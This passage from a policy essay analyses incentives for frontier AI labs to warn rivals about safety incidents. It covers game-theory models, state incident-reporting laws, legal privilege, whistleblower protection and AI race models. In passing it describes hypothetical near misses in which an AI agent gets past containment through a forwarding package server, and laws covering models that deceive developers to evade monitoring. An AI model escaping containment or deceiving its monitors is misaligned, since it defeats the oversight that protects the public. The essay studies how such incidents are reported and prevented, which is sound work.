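G is the value of the warnings a lab gets from rivals because it reported, and A is the lab's own benefit from fewer accidents across the industry. C is the competitive advantage the lab gives up, L is the expected cost of lawsuits and penalties, and R is the damage to its reputation.

This example of the near-miss case uses invented numbers. Each of six labs has one near miss a year to report, and a warning is worth $2 million to each rival that receives it. A serious accident at any lab would cost every lab $200 million in lost customers and stricter rules. Each report makes such an accident one percentage point less likely, which is worth another $2 million to every lab, including the sender. Each report costs the sender $1 million in lost advantage, $4 million in expected legal costs (a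 2% chance of losing $200 million) and $1 million in reputation.

| $ millions | Warnings arrive anyway | Only contributors get warnings |
|---|---|---|
| G: rivals' warnings that depend on reporting | 0 | 10 |
| A: fewer accidents in the industry | 2 | 2 |
| C + L + R: total cost of reporting | 6 | 6 |
| Net gain from reporting | −4 | +6 |

If all six labs report, each is $16 million better off than if none does (10 + 12 − 6). But if labs receive warnings whether or not they report, a lab that stays silent while the other five report is $20 million better off, so each lab is tempted to stay silent.

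Conditional access solves this problem for the near miss but not for the evaluation case. If revealing a strong unreleased model costs the sender $20 million in lost advantage instead of $1 million, the sender loses $25 million by reporting and gains at most $12 million.

Conditional access also gives labs little reason to report their most serious findings. A lab can keep its access by reporting a harmless finding, and reporting a serious one as well earns it no further access. The intermediary would have to judge the quality of reports, perhaps by checking a sample against the lab's incident log. Cutting off labs that don't report is also dangerous, because a lab that misses a warning may have an accident that hurts other people. It would be safer to send urgent alerts to every lab and reserve the detailed analysis for contributors, although the Agri Stats settlement suggests that even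 this could lead to an antitrust complaint.

### What economists' models predict

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and what share of the results to pass on. In the simplest version of the model, shared results protect the other firm as if it had spent the money itself.

Suppose each firm, acting alone, would spend $10 million on protection. If both pass on half of what they learn, each can spend $6.7 million and get another $3.3 million worth of protection from the other. Both are as safe as before for a third less money. But if one firm stops sharing, the other has to spend $10 million again. The firm that stopped still receives half the benefit of that spending, so it needs to spend only $5 million. Both firms have this incentive to stop sharing, and when they can choose freely,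 the only equilibrium in the model is for neither to share anything.

Gordon and colleagues assumed that neither firm profits when the other is hacked, so free-riding alone produces this result. AI labs have a further reason to keep quiet, because they can win customers from a rival that has an accident. The little evidence available in 2003 fitted the model. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company told no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an industry sharing center.

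The model also shows that sharing can make a firm slightly less safe. In one example, a firm that receives information cuts its own spending, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose. If an AI lab similarly cut its own testing, the public would bear part of the extra risk.

Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the other's losses. For example, if firm B has a 10% chance of a $100 million breach when firm A shares everything, A receives a fixed $10 million and pays $100 million if the breach happens. A breaks even on average if it shares everything, but loses $5 million on average if it holds back and B's risk rises to 15%. The sharing body would need to know how likely each breach was and what it would cost, and nobody can estimate this well for a dangerous AI capability. Gordon and colleagues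 also mention subsidies, variable fees, insurance and regulation. A membership fee that falls when a lab sends useful reports would be much easier to run.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. In the model, two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a firm if the information leaks, but it also makes customers trust both firms' products more. If the gain in trust is large enough, sharing by one firm encourages the other to share more. Sharing is worth more to larger firms and in more competitive industries, which is promising for sharing among AI labs.

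The firms share less than would be best for society, even when they coordinate to maximise their joint profits. Part of their gain comes from weaker price competition, at their customers' expense.

Free-riding can return when sharing lowers a rival's cost of serving each customer, because the rival can then cut its prices. The two test cases differ in roughly this way. A near-miss report mainly protects the industry's reputation, while an elicitation method could help a rival build a better product. But this comparison assumes that sharing reassures customers. If news of near misses frightened them away from every lab, the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model would share nothing.

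Their model also predicts that firms share more, and both earn higher profits, when one commits first and the other responds. OpenAI's published timetable for disclosing misalignment is a commitment of this kind, although it promises public disclosure, not early warnings to rivals. If the model is right, one large lab could start the exchange by promising to report its containment failures for a year, whatever the others do.

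### What the law makes labs report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
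- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the last of these can happen without harm, so only it could cover a near miss. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same list. The Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead sets deadlines according to the type of harm. Companies sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

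| Rules | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Near misses | Who receives the report | What reaches rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only deception by a model | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only deception by a model | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
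| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Nearly the same | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Probably only deception by a model | State emergency agency and attorney general | Yearly report from 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to report them | EU AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Nothing routinely |

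The Illinois recipients come from a statement by Illinois Senate Democrats, and the 2029 date from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

The lab would probably not have to report the near miss under any of these rules, because the agent hurt nobody and only used a package server that forwarded its requests. If the agent had disguised its traffic to fool the lab's monitoring, the American laws might apply, but only if the deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

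The yearly summaries will be little use as warnings. An incident in early January 2027 might not appear in New York's summary for a year, and the summary must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. New York could improve on this without a new statute. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the new office can write rules requiring more reporting or publication after an incident. It could perhaps use this power to have developers send one another short alerts without identifying details.

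The most useful rule for the evaluation case requires a large developer in California or New York to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. Rivals would therefore probably learn something about the laboratory result, but perhaps only on launch day. The lab may redact trade secrets if it describes, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and if it keeps the full version for five years.

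Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. California's ban isn't limited to public statements, so it might also apply to a lab's warning to its rivals. That would give them more reason to believe the warning, and the exception should protect a lab that makes an honest mistake in a hurry.

Short deadlines don't have to make reports unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum warns against timelines that leave no time to find an incident's cause, but New York's form will require only the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend their reports if they learn more.

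The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies that could face it, since each brings in more than $500 million a year. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the invented example, a lab saved $4 million by staying silent. If it faced the same costs for an incident it had to report, and expected a 30% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine would add only $300,000 to the expected cost of silence. An earlier version of California's bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That would have added $3 million, still less than the $4 million saved.

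### What labs promise in their own frameworks

The large labs also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they find and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

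These scores cover risk management as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about sharing with rivals. But the assessment also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a promise.

A clearer promise could be legally binding, because California and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. For example, a lab could promise in its framework to tell the Forum's other members within 24 hours whenever an agent gets through a containment barrier. If it kept such an escape to itself, the state attorney general could take it to court. But this also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. States could counter that by requiring every framework to explain when and how the developer will warn its rivals, which isn't among the ten topics California's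 law lists.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Candour probably became legally riskier for labs in autumn 2026. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

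A shared warning makes it easier to argue that a later accident was foreseeable, whether it happens at the lab that sent the warning or at one that received it. Some labs might therefore prefer not to receive warnings.

American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. Companies can usually keep confidential legal advice out of court, but they risk losing that protection if they share the advice with a competitor. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, so a journalist can't get a copy from the state, but neither law stops a court from ordering the lab to produce its own copy.

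### The privilege that hospitals have

Hospitals had a similar problem, because a frank account of a medical error could help an injured patient win a lawsuit. In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to patient safety organizations. These organizations can study reports from many hospitals and pass on the lessons without identifying anyone.

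The act makes this material privileged, so a court in a malpractice case can't order the hospital or the organization to hand it over, and the patient's lawyers can't use it as evidence. This protection is broader than pilots' immunity, which doesn't stop private lawsuits.

The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. Patients can still get their medical records, and nurses can still testify about what they saw. A judge can also allow protected material into a criminal case if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

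Critics object that such a privilege lets hospitals hide wrongdoing by sending embarrassing documents to a safety organization. Courts have set some limits. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a hospital tried to keep a patient's family from seeing reports about harmful incidents. Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege didn't apply, because state law already required hospitals to keep those records.

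A similar law for AI would protect a lab's warning to an intermediary and its analysis of what went wrong, but not its original logs. In the near-miss case, a plaintiff could still use the logs to show that staff took 40 minutes to stop the agent. But the lab could give the intermediary a frank explanation of why they took so long, because that explanation could not be used in court.

If this cut the expected legal cost in the invented example from $4 million to $500,000, the total cost of reporting would fall to $2.5 million, still more than the $2 million gain from fewer accidents. If the intermediary also removed the lab's name and cut the damage to its reputation from $1 million to $250,000, the total would fall to $1.75 million. The lab would then have a reason to report even if it could receive its rivals' warnings without reporting.

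The objection about wrongdoing is stronger for AI than for medicine. An injured patient usually knows that something went wrong and can ask for the records, but people outside a lab may never hear that its agent escaped, and only the lab has the logs. Congress should therefore protect only labs that preserve their logs and promptly tell any outsiders whom an incident affected. It should also exclude from protection any reports that state laws require, as the Florida court did with hospital records. The public could then hold labs to account for the most serious incidents, while near misses below the states' thresholds would be protected.

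### Employees as a check

A lab that wants to hide an incident needs the staff who dealt with it to stay silent. California's law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

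Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Illinois has similar rules, and employees there can also use the attorney general's hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

This protection could change a lab's decision more than the fines do. Suppose a lab saves $4 million by not reporting an incident but would lose $20 million in trust and legal costs if caught hiding it. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is $2 million, less than the lab saves. At 30%, the expected loss is $6 million, and reporting becomes the cheaper choice. The annual independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could raise the chance of discovery further if auditors compare a lab's internal records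 with what it told the state.

California's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although other staff keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, so the special protections may not cover outside testers. They also don't cover an engineer who warns a rival lab directly. Excluding direct warnings is reasonable, because an employee with a grudge could pass on trade secrets and call them a warning. But a law that made shared reports privileged could safely let employees take concerns to the intermediary, which could check them and alert the other labs. The law should also state that the privilege never stops an employee from going to the authorities.

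## Could a shared warning speed up the race?

A lab that warns its rivals about a dangerous capability also tells them that the capability is within reach, and they can often guess who has reached it. The warning might make them more careful or make them hurry. No mechanism can remove the information that the capability is within reach, because that is what the warning has to convey. Two mathematical models of technology races give some support to the worry that a warning would make rivals hurry. But both leave out the main purpose of a warning, which is to correct a rival's idea of how dangerous something is.

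### When true information does harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Some hazards come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and others from just a general idea. Bostrom notes that demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can by itself make someone else more likely to succeed.

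In the evaluation case, a one-line warning that a model helps novices with laboratory work could create three of the hazards on Bostrom's list, even though it contains no dangerous data. Rivals learn that the result is achievable (an idea hazard), they start paying more attention to biology (an attention hazard), and the sender loses some of its lead (a competitiveness hazard). Of these, only the idea and attention hazards could endanger the public.

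Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can make others more curious about it, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. A lab that called its warning too hazardous to share would be protecting its lead as well as the public.

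### The fission secret

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, after learning that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing such research. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Enrico Fermi, who was running the uranium experiments at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested this to him.

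On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also studying whether splitting uranium releases neutrons, that he might soon propose a ban on publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research but didn't mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect that he would publish first. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

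Szilard's group then proposed a scheme much like the one AI labs need. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and Fermi reluctantly went along.

Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy, and his team feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the pact. They also doubted that a few refugees could hold everyone to it, and a misleading news report suggested that Americans had already announced the discovery. Later in April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle, but that an agreement would have to cover every laboratory likely to take up the question.

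On 22 April the French published an estimate that each split nucleus releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart credits the paper with setting off official research programmes in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This is good evidence for the objection to warnings, since a rough number without a bomb design was enough to start a race between governments.

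Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon wouldn't work, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. But the secrecy also held back allies, because British scientists and the French scientists who had fled to Britain chose the same form of hydrogen.

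That summer, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which American journals sent doubtful papers. It withheld the sensitive ones from publication and circulated them among a small group. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), calls the arrangement very successful and stresses that it was voluntary. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission had disappeared from foreign journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to act. AI labs that suddenly stopped publishing biology results could attract similar attention.

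The comparison is limited because the physicists wanted to keep a weapon from an enemy, while a lab sharing an evaluation finding wants its competitors to avoid an accident or stop a misuse that would hurt everyone. Szilard's private exchange of manuscripts is therefore a closer precedent for a warning than the later censorship is.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five ingredients:

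- The number of teams, *n*.
- Each team's capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team's safety level, *s*, which it chooses between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Each team's score, *c* − *s*. The highest score wins, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity, *e*. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

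The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only its own safety level. Armstrong and colleagues work out the risk of disaster for three levels of knowledge. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

| What each team knows | Risk when µ = 2 and *e* = 1 | Risk when µ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
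| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75, half its capability, and the risk is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival is only 0.3 behind and could overtake it by dropping all precautions. To stay ahead, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%.

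If the weaker team's capability is instead 0.5, making this public lets the stronger team be completely safe and still win, so the risk falls from 25% to zero. Knowing the teams' capabilities therefore makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. The averages in the table depend on how often each kind of race occurs and how much the teams mind losing.

### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption for a race between two states. A lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 65% chance of winning when decisiveness is 6 and a 99% chance when it is 50.

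Their results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues when decisiveness is high. When it is low, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because teams gain little by cutting corners and those that know they are far behind stop trying to catch up. In one example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness passes 6.

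The two models share most of their other assumptions, including that each gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount, that a disaster hurts everyone equally, and that someone outside the race decides what the teams know. In both, complete ignorance is at least as safe as each team knowing only its own capability, though a lab that tests its own models can hardly choose ignorance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which any team's carelessness can cause a disaster, not just the winner's. This makes every team less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This model describes AI labs better than the basic version does, since an agent can escape from any lab that runs one.

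The historical examples in their paper are suggestive but weak as tests. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States built them quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the prediction that a state which thinks it is behind will take more risks, but the number of missiles a country built doesn't show how carefully it built them.

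### What the models leave out

In both models, every team already knows exactly how likely a given amount of carelessness is to cause a disaster, so teams could learn only who is ahead from a warning. Real labs don't know this likelihood, and they can learn from an evaluation result or a near miss that they have underestimated it.

To add such a mistake to the first model, take µ = 2 and *e* = 1 again, with each team knowing only its own capability, and suppose both teams believe that skimping is only 80% as likely to cause a disaster as it really is. They take fewer precautions, and the true risk is 55% instead of 33%. A warning that corrected the mistake but also revealed both capabilities would reduce the risk to 42%. If the teams had believed that skimping was 95% as likely to cause a disaster as it really is, the true risk would have been 38%, and the same warning would have raised it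 to 42%. The warning would leave the risk unchanged if that figure were about 92%.

These percentages mean little outside the model, but they suggest that the disagreement should be about how well rivals already understand the danger. A warning is worth sending if they have seriously underestimated it, but may do harm if they already understood it and learn only that they are behind. In the evaluation case, rivals probably have underestimated the danger, because written tests poorly predict what novices can do in a laboratory and few AI labs run hands-on trials.

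Both race models also exaggerate how much a warning would reveal, because they assume one race with one prize. In practice, labs release new AI models every few months and test one another's as soon as they are on sale. Rivals would therefore mostly learn from a warning about an unreleased model what they would soon have found out anyway. However, the leading labs are close together, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's hacking models within months. In both race models, public knowledge makes races worse when they are close.

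Smaller developers are less of a worry. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard with low capability doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If that holds for companies, fear of a race is a poor reason not to warn startups.

### Ways to reveal less

**Delaying the warning** until the lab's lead matters less would give rivals less time to add safeguards. Suppose a rival will release a comparable model in 120 days and needs 56 days for a hands-on trial. An immediate warning leaves it 64 days after the trial to add safeguards, and a warning after 30 days leaves 34. If the warning comes after 90 days, the rival can't finish the trial before release. Waiting could also make the race worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures, which is when news of a rival's strength is most dangerous.

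**Vague thresholds.** The lab could report only that a model had passed an agreed level, such as a 1.5-fold increase in novices' success, instead of the exact 2.25. This can hide the size of a lead, but a surprising alert still reveals that some lab has one. How much the alert reveals depends on where the labs set the level. If each of the other five labs had an even chance of having passed it, a receiver would already have thought it 97% likely that at least one had, so the alert would do little to warn or provoke anyone. If each had a 5% chance, the receiver would have put the figure at 23% and would learn much more from the alert about both the danger and the race.

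Leaving the sender's name off an alert doesn't hide that the capability is possible. It could even spread the pressure to race, because all five receivers might conclude that they are behind, as the US Air Force did. Receivers also can't judge an anonymous sender's reliability, so an intermediary would have to vouch for the result. A matching escrow would avoid the added pressure, but only because most labs would get no warning.

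**Safeguards without scores.** The lab could send its rivals the filter it built to catch requests for hazardous laboratory help, along with the harmless test tasks, without revealing how its own AI performed. Precautions would then slow every lab down less. If they slowed labs only half as much in the first model, with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk would fall from 42% to 23% even when both capabilities are public. That is lower than the 33% risk when capabilities are private and precautions slow labs by the full amount.

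The main drawback is that a rival can't tell how urgent the filter is, so it might leave it switched off, especially if the filter also blocks legitimate scientists. A filter for an unusual subject would also hint at what the sender had found, so labs should exchange safeguards on a regular schedule, whether or not they have found anything worrying. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a stricter bargain, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Between companies, a promise to give up a technology would raise the same antitrust problem as an agreement to slow down.

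In the near-miss case, the lab's message is almost entirely a description of the safeguard, which reveals little about the lab's model, so the lab has little reason to delay the message or make it vague.
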